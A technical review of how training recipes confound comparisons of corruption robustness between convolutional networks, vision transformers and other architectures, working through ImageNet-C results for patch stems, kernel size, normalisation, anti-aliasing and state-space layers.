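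*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studied how newer training recipes affect ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, then compared the two under the same training. But the paper's introduction compares networks without matching their training. It reports an mCE of 47.7 for the paper's own transformer-based network, FAN, which is 29.0 points better than ResNet-50. That puts ResNet-50 at 76.7, the figure Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2019. In Yang and colleagues' tests, torchvision's newer recipe lowers ResNet-50's mCE to 66.5, which would remove about a third of FAN's lead.

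Studies with a shared recipe can also reach opposite conclusions about the same families. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures with what they call aligned settings, such as the same augmentation for every network. They found convolutional networks more robust than transformers on ImageNet-C, where the five best networks were all convolutional, led by ResNeXt-101. Bai and colleagues, however, found DeiTs ahead of ResNets at every size they compared.

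One likely reason is that the shared recipe suited the convolutional networks better. In Tang and colleagues' ranking on clean images, the top four networks are convolutional and Swin-B, a transformer, is fifth. With its own recipe, Swin-B reaches 83.4% accuracy, more than a ResNet-152 reached with any of Wightman and colleagues' recipes. If the shared recipe held the transformers back on clean images, it probably raised their corruption error as well.

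Tang and colleagues also varied training techniques, such as label smoothing and the choice of optimiser. They treated architecture and training as two "orthogonal factors", comparing different architectures under the same techniques and different techniques on the same architecture. Varying one factor at a time can't show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

*Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) fine-tuned convolutional networks and transformers with the same settings to isolate the effect of architecture. These settings included SGD, the optimiser usually used for ResNets. The paper acknowledges that other settings, such as a higher weight decay, might have suited the transformers better, but it still attributes the differences in test accuracy to architecture.

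### Four ways to compare architectures

| Protocol | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | Which network does better under that recipe | Whether the ranking would hold under another recipe |
| Best recipe for each network | Which network does better after someone has tuned both | Whether the gap comes from the architecture or from a more thorough search |
| Equal tuning budget | Which network does better for a given cost of tuning | What a larger or differently spent budget would change |
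| Full factorial design (every network with every recipe) | How the gap between networks varies across the recipes tested | Anything about recipes outside the set |

Comparing two networks under a shared recipe takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and is much better than comparing a new network with one trained ten years ago. The comparison is most convincing when the recipe was developed for the network that does worse.

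Giving each network its best recipe is closer to what someone choosing a classifier wants to know. On clean images, DeiT-S then reaches 80.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 reaches 79.9%. But this protocol requires deciding what "best" means. Wightman and colleagues tuned A2 and T2 for clean accuracy, and A2 includes CutMix, which has repeatedly raised clean accuracy without lowering corruption error. The recipe that gives a network its lowest mCE may be quite different.

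Giving each network the same tuning budget limits the advantage one can gain from a more extensive search. But the budget can be measured in trials or in computation, and the choice can change the result, because a slower network completes fewer trials in the same time.

Of the four designs, only the full factorial measures the interaction directly, but it takes a lot of computation. Based on Wightman and colleagues' training times, five runs of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with each of two 300-epoch recipes would take about 4,900 GPU-hours on their hardware, or nearly a month on an eight-GPU machine. A large laboratory could manage that, but it is a lot for a comparison of just two networks.

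*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) comes closest to a large-scale factorial design, though it studies adversarial fine-tuning and not ordinary training. It fine-tunes 40 pre-trained networks on each of six small datasets with two losses and three fine-tuning schedules, giving 1,440 configurations. It tests every configuration on clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack and a mixture of 11 common corruptions. Each configuration gets its own search for settings such as the learning rate and weight decay, limited to 140 minutes of computation. The guide criticises Tang and colleagues, among others, for using the same values of these settings for every network.

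The study fine-tunes all 40 networks with every combination of loss, schedule and dataset, under an equal tuning budget, but it doesn't pair every architecture with every type of pre-training. ViT-B appears in eight pre-trained versions, ResNet-50 in two and each of the smallest networks in only one. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of an architecture from the effect of its pre-training.

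Even so, it found clear interactions. One of the two losses, TRADES, trains on clean images and penalises the network when an attack changes its predictions. The other trains on the attacked images. Over 50 epochs, TRADES gave better results than the other loss for convolutional networks and hybrids, but the two were about equal for attention-based networks. A study that used only the second loss would have underrated convolutional networks.

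The fine-tuning schedule also affected the rankings. Networks with adversarial pre-training took the top three places after five epochs of fine-tuning, and also when only the final layer was trained. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth, and convolutional networks led on all six datasets.

These rankings combine all five kinds of test, so they don't show which architecture is most robust to corruptions alone. Each test set also has at most 1,000 images. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so the averages over many configurations are more reliable than the order of any two networks.

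## Architectural components retested under a fixed recipe

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in many parts besides self-attention, so a gap that remains under a shared recipe doesn't show which part is responsible. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) put other parts of the transformer into convolutional networks one at a time and measured the error on ImageNet-C after each change. Two of the four researchers, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, had also worked on the paper that credited self-attention.

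They trained all their networks of about DeiT-S's size with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe. The recipe comes from work on transformers and includes AdamW and CutMix, both of which raised ResNet-50's corruption error in Bai and colleagues' shorter runs. If it favours either side, it favours DeiT-S, so a convolutional network that catches up under it is fairly strong evidence.

Their starting points are four convolutional networks that need about as much computation as DeiT-S. All four use depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter looks at only one channel, so that large filters are cheap. The networks differ in the order of the layers inside each block:

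- The depth-wise block narrows the channels, applies the depth-wise convolution and widens the channels again.
- The inverted block widens the channels fourfold, applies the depth-wise convolution and narrows them.
- The up-inverted block applies the depth-wise convolution first, then widens and narrows.
- The down-inverted block widens and narrows first, then applies the depth-wise convolution.

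These networks reach 79.6% to 80.0% accuracy on clean images, about the same as DeiT-S (79.8%). Their error on ImageNet-C is 47.7% to 50.1%, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-S and 51.2% for ResNet-50. The newer blocks closed the gap in clean accuracy but left most of the gap in robustness.

These figures are plain mean errors. Wang and colleagues list 41.6 for ConvNeXt-T and 48.4 for Swin-T, whose published mCEs are 53.2 and 62.0. The ratio of listed figure to published mCE is 0.78 for both models, the same as for the DeiTs.

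### A baseline line for these networks

Many of the changes also move clean accuracy, so the raw errors need the correction that effective robustness provides. Seventeen of the convolutional networks keep the ordinary ResNet input layers: ResNet-50, the four starting points and 12 variants with activation layers removed. A regression on their logit accuracies gives

$$\text{logit}(\text{corrupted}) = 1.136 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{clean}) - 1.511$$

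with an $R^2$ of 0.985. DeiT-S has 79.8% clean accuracy, a logit of 1.374. The line predicts a corrupted logit of 0.050, which is 51.2% accuracy. DeiT-S actually gets 57.2%, so its effective robustness is +6.0 points.

The baseline has only 17 networks, and choosing them was a judgement. Removing activations lowered the clean accuracy of seven of them to below 75%, while the other ten lie between 78.4% and 80.7%. The slope therefore depends mostly on the difference between these two groups, and the high $R^2$ partly reflects the spread in accuracy. The three plain ResNets that Bai and colleagues trained for 300 epochs also lie above the line, by 1.4 points for ResNet-50, 2.2 for ResNet-101 and 3.7 for ResNet-200. Differences of a point or two from this line shouldn't carry much weight.

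### Patch size

The input layers of an ordinary ResNet, called the stem, are a 7×7 filter that moves two pixels at a time and 3×3 max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. Together they shrink the image fourfold on each side. A vision transformer's stem applies a single patch-sized filter once to each patch. Wang and colleagues gave their networks patches 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. They removed later shrinking steps so that the final grid stayed the same size, and added blocks to keep the amount of computation constant.

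Each cell below gives clean accuracy, mean error on corrupted images and effective robustness relative to the 17-network line. The last row is for a stem of four 3×3 convolutions, which together also shrink the image sixteenfold.

| Stem | Depth-wise | Inverted | Up-inverted | Down-inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet stem | 79.7 / 50.1 / −1.2 | 80.0 / 47.7 / +0.7 | 79.7 / 47.9 / +1.0 | 79.6 / 49.0 / +0.1 |
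| 4-pixel patches | 79.6 / 51.2 / −2.1 | 80.2 / 48.8 / −0.8 | 80.0 / 48.9 / −0.5 | 79.8 / 48.6 / +0.2 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.9 / 47.6 / +1.0 | 79.8 / 45.4 / +3.4 | 79.8 / 46.3 / +2.5 | 79.6 / 46.2 / +2.9 |
| 16-pixel patches | 78.5 / 44.3 / +6.7 | 77.9 / 42.5 / +9.5 | 77.9 / 43.9 / +8.1 | 78.0 / 43.8 / +8.0 |
| Four 3×3 convolutions | 79.6 / 48.4 / +0.7 | 79.9 / 46.2 / +2.4 | 79.1 / 48.4 / +1.6 | 79.3 / 49.0 / +0.6 |

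Four-pixel patches raised the error in three of the four networks, by about one point each. Sixteen-pixel patches lowered it in all four, by 4.0 to 5.8 points, though they also reduced clean accuracy by one to two points. Someone who tested only 4-pixel patches would have concluded that patches don't help.

The choice of baseline line changes the size of these effects but not the ranking of the two groups:

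| Baseline | DeiT-S | Four networks with 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| 17 networks with the ResNet stem | +6.0 | +6.7 to +9.5 |
| Line recovered from Taori and colleagues' data | +5.1 | +6.4 to +9.4 |
| Bai and colleagues' three ResNets, 300 epochs | +3.7 | +5.2 to +8.4 |

Noise theory offers a plausible reason for the change of sign. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove that if a stem's filter mostly passes coarse patterns, the noise energy that gets through falls with the square of the filter's width:

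$$\gamma(k) \le \frac{C}{k^2}$$

Here $k$ is the width in pixels, $\gamma$ the share of the noise energy that remains and $C$ a constant. Intuitively, a filter that averages over more pixels cancels more of their independent errors. By this rule, a 4-pixel patch leaves about three times as much noise as the ResNet's 7-pixel filter, an 8-pixel patch about three quarters as much and a 16-pixel patch about a fifth. The change from more noise than the ResNet to less falls between 4 and 8 pixels, which is where the results change sign.

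The match is only rough, because the rule covers only Gaussian noise and ignores the max pooling. The rule does fit the weak results of the four 3×3 convolutions, which also produce a coarse grid but let the noise reach the nonlinear layers before much averaging. Lower resolution alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of the 16-pixel patches.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger patches are better, but their conclusion probably shouldn't be extended beyond 16 pixels or to transformers. Kim and colleagues tested released ViT-B models that share one pre-training recipe and differ in patch size. With Gaussian noise added, accuracy was 73.5% for 8-pixel patches, 71.2% for 16 and 65.3% for 32. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.8% to 84.5% and 80.7%. Kim and colleagues recommend large patches because the models with larger patches climbed in their ranking of 1,174 models once noise was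 added. But a climb in ranking is a relative measure, much like effective robustness, and the ViT-B model that climbed furthest was the least accurate on noisy images.

Image resolution can have the same kind of effect as patch size. For one ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone, raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels increased clean accuracy from 79.2% to 81.1% but lowered accuracy under noise from 62.2% to 60.2%. Resolution is part of the recipe, and a 16-pixel patch covers less of the scene in a 384-pixel image than in a 224-pixel one, so a claim about patch size holds only for a given resolution.

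### Fewer activation and normalisation layers

A ResNet block has an activation function after each of its three convolutions, while a transformer block has fewer. Wang and colleagues kept only one activation function in each ResNet block and tested all three positions. Each table cell gives mean error on corrupted images and effective robustness.

| Block | All three kept | Only the first | Only the second | Only the third |
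|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 50.1 / −1.2 | 58.6 / −1.8 | 60.5 / −1.4 | 50.5 / −1.0 |
| Inverted | 47.7 / +0.7 | 46.4 / +0.7 | 48.5 / −0.6 | 59.5 / +0.6 |
| Up-inverted | 47.9 / +1.0 | 65.0 / +1.0 | 47.3 / +0.9 | 64.4 / +0.6 |
| Down-inverted | 49.0 / +0.1 | 46.6 / +0.5 | 63.3 / −0.1 | 65.1 / −0.2 |

Keeping only the first activation improved the inverted network by 1.3 points and made the up-inverted one worse by 17.1. This is probably because the first activation acts on the widened channels in the inverted block but comes before the widening in the up-inverted block. The up-inverted block then has nothing nonlinear between the layer that widens and the layer that narrows. Two linear layers in a row can do no more than one, so the block loses most of its capacity. The same explanation covers the other damaged networks in the table. Whenever the remaining activation acts on the wide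 channels, the error stays within a point of the original or improves.

Effective robustness barely changes, even in the networks whose clean accuracy fell sharply. Keeping only the first activation in the up-inverted network lowers its clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%. The regression line then predicts 34.0% accuracy on corrupted images, and the network gets 35.0%. No variant's effective robustness differs from that of its block's starting point by more than 1.4 points. Some of this agreement is automatic because the regression included these 12 networks, but a line with two fitted parameters can hide little of a real effect among 17 points. Removing activations mostly makes a network better or worse overall, and its corruption error changes accordingly.

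Wang and colleagues then removed two of the three batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using statistics from the training images, leaving only the one after the first convolution. The error changed from 50.5% to 49.3% in the depth-wise network, 46.4% to 47.0% in the inverted, 47.3% to 45.0% in the up-inverted and 46.6% to 46.4% in the down-inverted. Together, having fewer activation and normalisation layers added between zero and 1.5 points of effective robustness over the starting networks. It also made training up to 23% faster, which may be the better reason to do it.

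Two rows of normalisation results for the inverted network are identical to two rows for the up-inverted network on all five test sets, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. The inverted network's 47.0% comes from one of these rows, so both that figure and the estimate of zero gain in effective robustness based on it are doubtful.

### Larger kernels and the combined networks

To imitate the wide reach of self-attention, Wang and colleagues enlarged the depth-wise filters from 3 pixels to between 5 and 13. Clean accuracy and robustness generally improved, with diminishing returns at the largest sizes. The larger filters added little computation in most of the blocks, about 0.3 billion operations per image at 13 pixels. In an ordinary ResNet-50, going from 3 to 5 pixels would raise computation from 4.1 to 7.4 billion operations per image.

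*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* also reports that convolutional networks with very large kernels match or beat vision transformers on six robustness benchmarks. That supports the idea in general but doesn't separate the effect of the kernels from that of the networks' other features. The combination experiments by Wang and colleagues isolate the kernels' effect better because they leave out one component at a time. Each cell gives mean error and effective robustness. The kernels are 11 pixels wide, or 7 for the inverted block, whose training became unstable with larger kernels.

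| Components | Depth-wise | Inverted | Up-inverted | Down-inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches, large kernels, fewer layers | 42.3 / +7.2 | 42.1 / +8.0 | 40.9 / +8.9 | 41.6 / +7.0 |
| Patches and large kernels | 42.5 / +7.6 | 41.1 / +8.7 | 43.7 / +8.1 | 43.7 / +8.0 |
| Patches and fewer layers | 43.0 / +7.7 | 41.7 / +7.9 | 41.5 / +8.5 | 40.7 / +8.2 |
| Large kernels and fewer layers | 45.2 / +2.5 | 46.7 / +0.3 | 42.9 / +3.0 | 43.6 / +2.4 |

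Every combination with 16-pixel patches has an effective robustness of 7 to 9 points, and the combination without them has at most 3. Patches alone gave 6.7 to 9.5 points. The other two components help mainly by raising clean accuracy one to two points above what patches alone achieve. This lowers corruption error by 0.4 to 3.0 points, but a better recipe could also provide this kind of gain.

The full combination isn't always the best. The inverted network does better without the reduced layers, and the down-inverted network does better without the large kernels, by about one point each. Without patches, the up-inverted network has 42.9% error, practically the same as DeiT-S, but its clean accuracy is 81.4%.

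### The credit given to self-attention

Bai and colleagues credited DeiT-S's remaining lead to its self-attention. The combined networks match DeiT-S on corrupted images without self-attention, so self-attention can't be necessary for this level of robustness. This also changes how three of Bai and colleagues' supporting results can be interpreted.

Their hybrid of ResNet-18 layers and a small transformer had self-attention but no 16-pixel patches, and it was less robust than DeiT-S. They expected this of a half-convolutional network, but a missing patch stem would explain it just as well. (The transformer part was also smaller, so the comparison is loose.)

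Wang and colleagues also repeated the distillation of DeiT-S into a convolutional network, using their own networks as students. The four starting networks still had 47.9% to 50.8% error after distillation, while the combined networks had 41.0% to 42.4%. Distillation changed no network's error by more than 1.1 points, so the student's design matters a great deal, as Bai and colleagues inferred, but the design feature that matters doesn't have to be self-attention.

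The comparison of DeiT with larger ResNets couldn't separate the effect of attention from that of patches, because DeiT has both. Swin-T uses self-attention but has 4-pixel patches, which may partly explain why it lacks DeiT's robustness to corruptions. Patch size alone can't explain this, though, because ConvNeXt-T also has 4-pixel patches, and its effective robustness against the 17-network line is +2.9 points, compared with −2.5 for Swin-T.

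Self-attention may still contribute something inside DeiT-S. Testing that would require replacing only the attention in DeiT-S, and Wang and colleagues worked in the other direction. DeiT-S also keeps a clear lead on ImageNet-A, with 19.9% accuracy against 11.8% to 14.0% for the combined networks. The lead shrinks when the test images are 320 pixels wide (23.6% against 19.0% to 22.3%), and Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are small. On ImageNet-R and on a test set of sketches, all four combined networks beat DeiT-S by about four points or more.

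### How far to trust a lead of half a point

The headline comparison on ImageNet-C is 42.3% against 42.8%, for the depth-wise network and DeiT-S. Both are single runs. Wang and colleagues later trained each combined network with three seeds and found these means and standard deviations:

| Network | First result (%) | Three seeds (%) | Lead of the mean over DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise | 42.3 | 41.7 ± 0.6 | 1.1 |
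| Inverted | 42.1 | 41.9 ± 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Up-inverted | 40.9 | 41.2 ± 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Down-inverted | 41.6 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 1.0 |

If DeiT-S varies between seeds as much as the depth-wise network does, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so a lead of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance. The repeated runs are stronger evidence, with an average lead of around one point, but Wang and colleagues didn't retrain DeiT-S. All four leads depend on a single DeiT-S run, and if that run was unlucky, all four are too large.

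Both groups trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with the DeiT recipe. Bai and colleagues got 78.1% clean accuracy and 50.3% mean corruption error, while Wang and colleagues got 78.4% and 51.2%. For ResNet-200, the errors were 40.8% and 42.2%. Overlapping groups using nominally identical training can therefore get errors that differ by about a point, which is twice the headline lead.

Wang and colleagues chose the best positions for the activation and normalisation layers using the same test sets on which they report the final results, which could also have made the new networks look more robust than they are. A large effect seems unlikely, since the means with new seeds are within 0.6 points of the first results. These convolutional networks seem to be about as robust to corruptions as DeiT-S, but it is less certain that they are more robust.

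At the size of DeiT-B, three of the four combined networks have 35.1% to 35.6% error and the depth-wise one has 38.8%, against 37.9% for DeiT-B. The three leads are bigger here, but Wang and colleagues trained the larger networks with ConvNeXt-B's recipe instead of DeiT's, which they note didn't improve performance much at this size. This comparison therefore doesn't hold the recipe fixed, and some of the 2.3 to 2.8 points may come from the training.

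They also tried structural re-parameterisation, which adds parallel branches with small kernels during training and merges them into one convolution afterwards. It lowered the down-inverted network's error from 41.6% to 38.1% but raised the up-inverted network's from 40.9% to 41.4%. The finished network has the same layers as one trained without the extra branches, so one could reasonably call this a change of recipe.

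### Anti-aliased pooling

When a network shrinks its internal image by keeping every second value, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Blurring the image first reduces it. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) proposed blur filters for this purpose and reported that they cut the error on ImageNet-C by 2.5%. The MaxBlur row in the AugMix comparison comes from this line of work.

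Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, argued that blur filters should be added only where the existing layers can't learn to blur. In a ResNet, this is mainly the shortcut that carries features around a block and shrinks them with a 1×1 convolution. Over three seeds, a blur filter there raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.5% to about 77.1%, while adding blur to all the layers lowered it to as little as 61%.

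How much anti-aliasing appears to help on ImageNet-C depends on which networks are compared. It appears to help most in the first two rows below, where the ResNet-50 is Hendrycks and Dietterich's published model. That model was trained by a different group from the anti-aliased network, and the image pipeline may also have differed. In the other two pairs, both networks were trained with RandAugment for 180 epochs.

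| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, published | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| Anti-aliased ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 22.5 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50 with RandAugment | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Anti-aliased ResNet-50 with RandAugment | 21.6 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 with Swish activation and RandAugment | 21.9 | 66.9 |
| Anti-aliased ResNet-50 with Swish and RandAugment | 21.2 | 64.9 |

The gain from anti-aliasing shrinks from 6.7 points of mCE to about 2 when both models are trained with RandAugment. Against the published model, anti-aliasing lowered the error on each of the three kinds of noise by 12 or 13 points. With RandAugment in both models, the error on noise changed by two points or less in either pair. The largest gain was 6 points, on glass blur in the pair without Swish and on pixelation in the pair with it.

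Based on the line recovered from Taori and colleagues' data, the improvement in clean accuracy alone would lower mCE by about three points in the first RandAugment pair and about two in the second, which leaves no effective robustness. Anti-aliasing still improves the network, and the gain in clean accuracy was largest with augmentation, at 1.1 points with RandAugment over 180 epochs compared with 0.4 points without it.

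For one corruption, a related change has held up better. Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling in ResNet-50's stem with average pooling, trained both versions on five small datasets with five seeds each, and tested them with Gaussian noise:

| Dataset | Max pooling (%) | Average pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 ± 0.9 | 49.3 ± 1.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2 ± 1.3 | 60.8 ± 1.9 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 ± 3.6 | 43.1 ± 3.1 |
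| Birds | 26.1 ± 1.7 | 26.8 ± 1.2 |
| Cars | 42.2 ± 2.8 | 51.2 ± 2.1 |

Average pooling was clearly better than max pooling on four datasets and made no real difference on birds. It should help because, in a flat region of the image, the average of nine noisy values is right on average and has a third of the original spread. The maximum of the same nine values is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations, because it selects whichever value the noise raised most.

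Pooling in the shortcuts also affects robustness to noise. Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50-D, which uses average pooling there, with ResNet-50-C, which uses the strided 1×1 convolution that Vasconcelos and colleagues identified as a weak point. ResNet-50-D was 1.3 to 12.7 points better under noise on the five test sets. Its 2.1-point lead on Pets means little because the results varied by about 10 points between seeds. The experiments covered only Gaussian noise and small datasets, with an ordinary recipe. The noise results of Vasconcelos and colleagues give reason to expect a smaller gain under strong augmentation, although that study blurred the max pooling instead of replacing it.

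### Normalisation layers

Researchers have long suspected that batch normalisation reduces robustness. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) found that it made networks worse on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. On the other corruptions, batch-normalised networks seemed to do better, in line with their slightly higher clean accuracy (1.3 points for VGG13). *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) similarly found that VGG16 was more robust to noise without normalisation and more robust to fog and contrast with it. Whether batch normalisation improves or worsens the average over all corruptions can therefore depend on how many kinds of noise the average includes.

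The effect also reverses between datasets. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) retrained ResNets with group or instance normalisation in place of batch normalisation. Within each image, group normalisation computes its statistics over groups of channels, and instance normalisation computes them for each channel separately.

| Normalisation (ResNet-50) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
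|---|---|---|
| Batch | 74.0 | 40.2 |
| Batch, with corrected statistics | 83.1 | |
| Group | higher than batch | 43.6 |
| Instance | 83.2 | lowest of the three |

Instance normalisation appeared to gain nine points on small images but was the worst choice on ImageNet. Group normalisation helped on both, gaining 3.4 points on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50 and 1.4 for ResNet-18, though a change in clean accuracy could account for part of these gains.

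At test time, batch normalisation normally uses averages stored from clean training images, which are wrong for noisy or foggy images. Re-estimating them from a few corrupted images, without changing any trained weights, closed almost the whole gap to instance normalisation on CIFAR-10-C. Much of the layer's apparent weakness therefore came from the averages used at test time.

*Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022) found that networks with no normalisation beat those with batch, layer or instance normalisation on CIFAR-10-C. To isolate the effect, the comparison left out data augmentation and dropout. This recipe is matched but impractical for a robust classifier, and the advantage could disappear under a modern one. The networks of Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. Under the DeiT recipe, removing two thirds of the normalisation layers improved two blocks by 1.2 and 2.3 points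 and made little difference to a third block, while the figure for the fourth is doubtful.

### State-space layers

State-space layers, best known from the Mamba architecture, are a more recent alternative to self-attention. They process the image patches as a sequence and update a running summary at each patch. Their computation therefore grows linearly with the number of patches, while that of self-attention grows quadratically.

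*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that the smallest VMamba, a vision network built on state space layers, beat Swin of the same size by 5.9 points on ImageNet-C. The next size up beat Swin by 5.6 points. At the base size, VMamba was either about one point better than the best transformer or worse than it. Swin is also a weak baseline on corruptions. ConvNeXt-T beats Swin-T by 6.8 points of mean error or 8.8 points of mCE, so a 5.9-point lead on either scale would leave VMamba behind ConvNeXt-T.

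A direct comparison on natural shifts gives a similar result. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) lists VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T at nearly equal clean accuracy (81.9%), so the choice of baseline line doesn't affect the comparison between them. VMamba-T averages 37.4% across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a sketch dataset, and ConvNeXt-T averages 36.9%. VMamba-T is three points ahead on ImageNet-A and one point behind on sketches. Swin-T, whose clean accuracy is one point lower, averages 34.0%.

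*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) tried to match the training by keeping the parameter count of its Mamba model unchanged and using a ViT-B's set-up with only minor adjustments, such as a looser limit on gradient size. The ViT was the most accurate on the shifted ImageNet sets, followed by Mamba, with a transformer using a simplified, linear form of attention clearly behind. Because the set-up came from the ViT, it may have favoured the ViT. These tests didn't include ImageNet-C either, so the early advantage of state-space layers on corruptions, which has shrunk in larger models and against stronger competing models, still lacks a matched retest.

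### Rotation-equivariant layers

The most thorough recent retest uses three-dimensional point clouds, not photographs. Some point cloud networks have rotation-equivariant layers, whose features rotate with the object, and one might expect this structure to make them robust in general. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) trained ten architectures with one recipe, each with and without an added loss that rewards invariance, using three seeds per setup for a total of 60 models.

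Both equivariant networks were in the bottom tier on corrupted point clouds in every repetition, with and without the added loss. PointNet++, an ordinary network, was among the best when trained with the added loss, at 82.3% accuracy on corrupted data. Its standard deviation across seeds was 2.0 points. Another top network had almost the same accuracy and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so either could have come out ahead in a single run of each.
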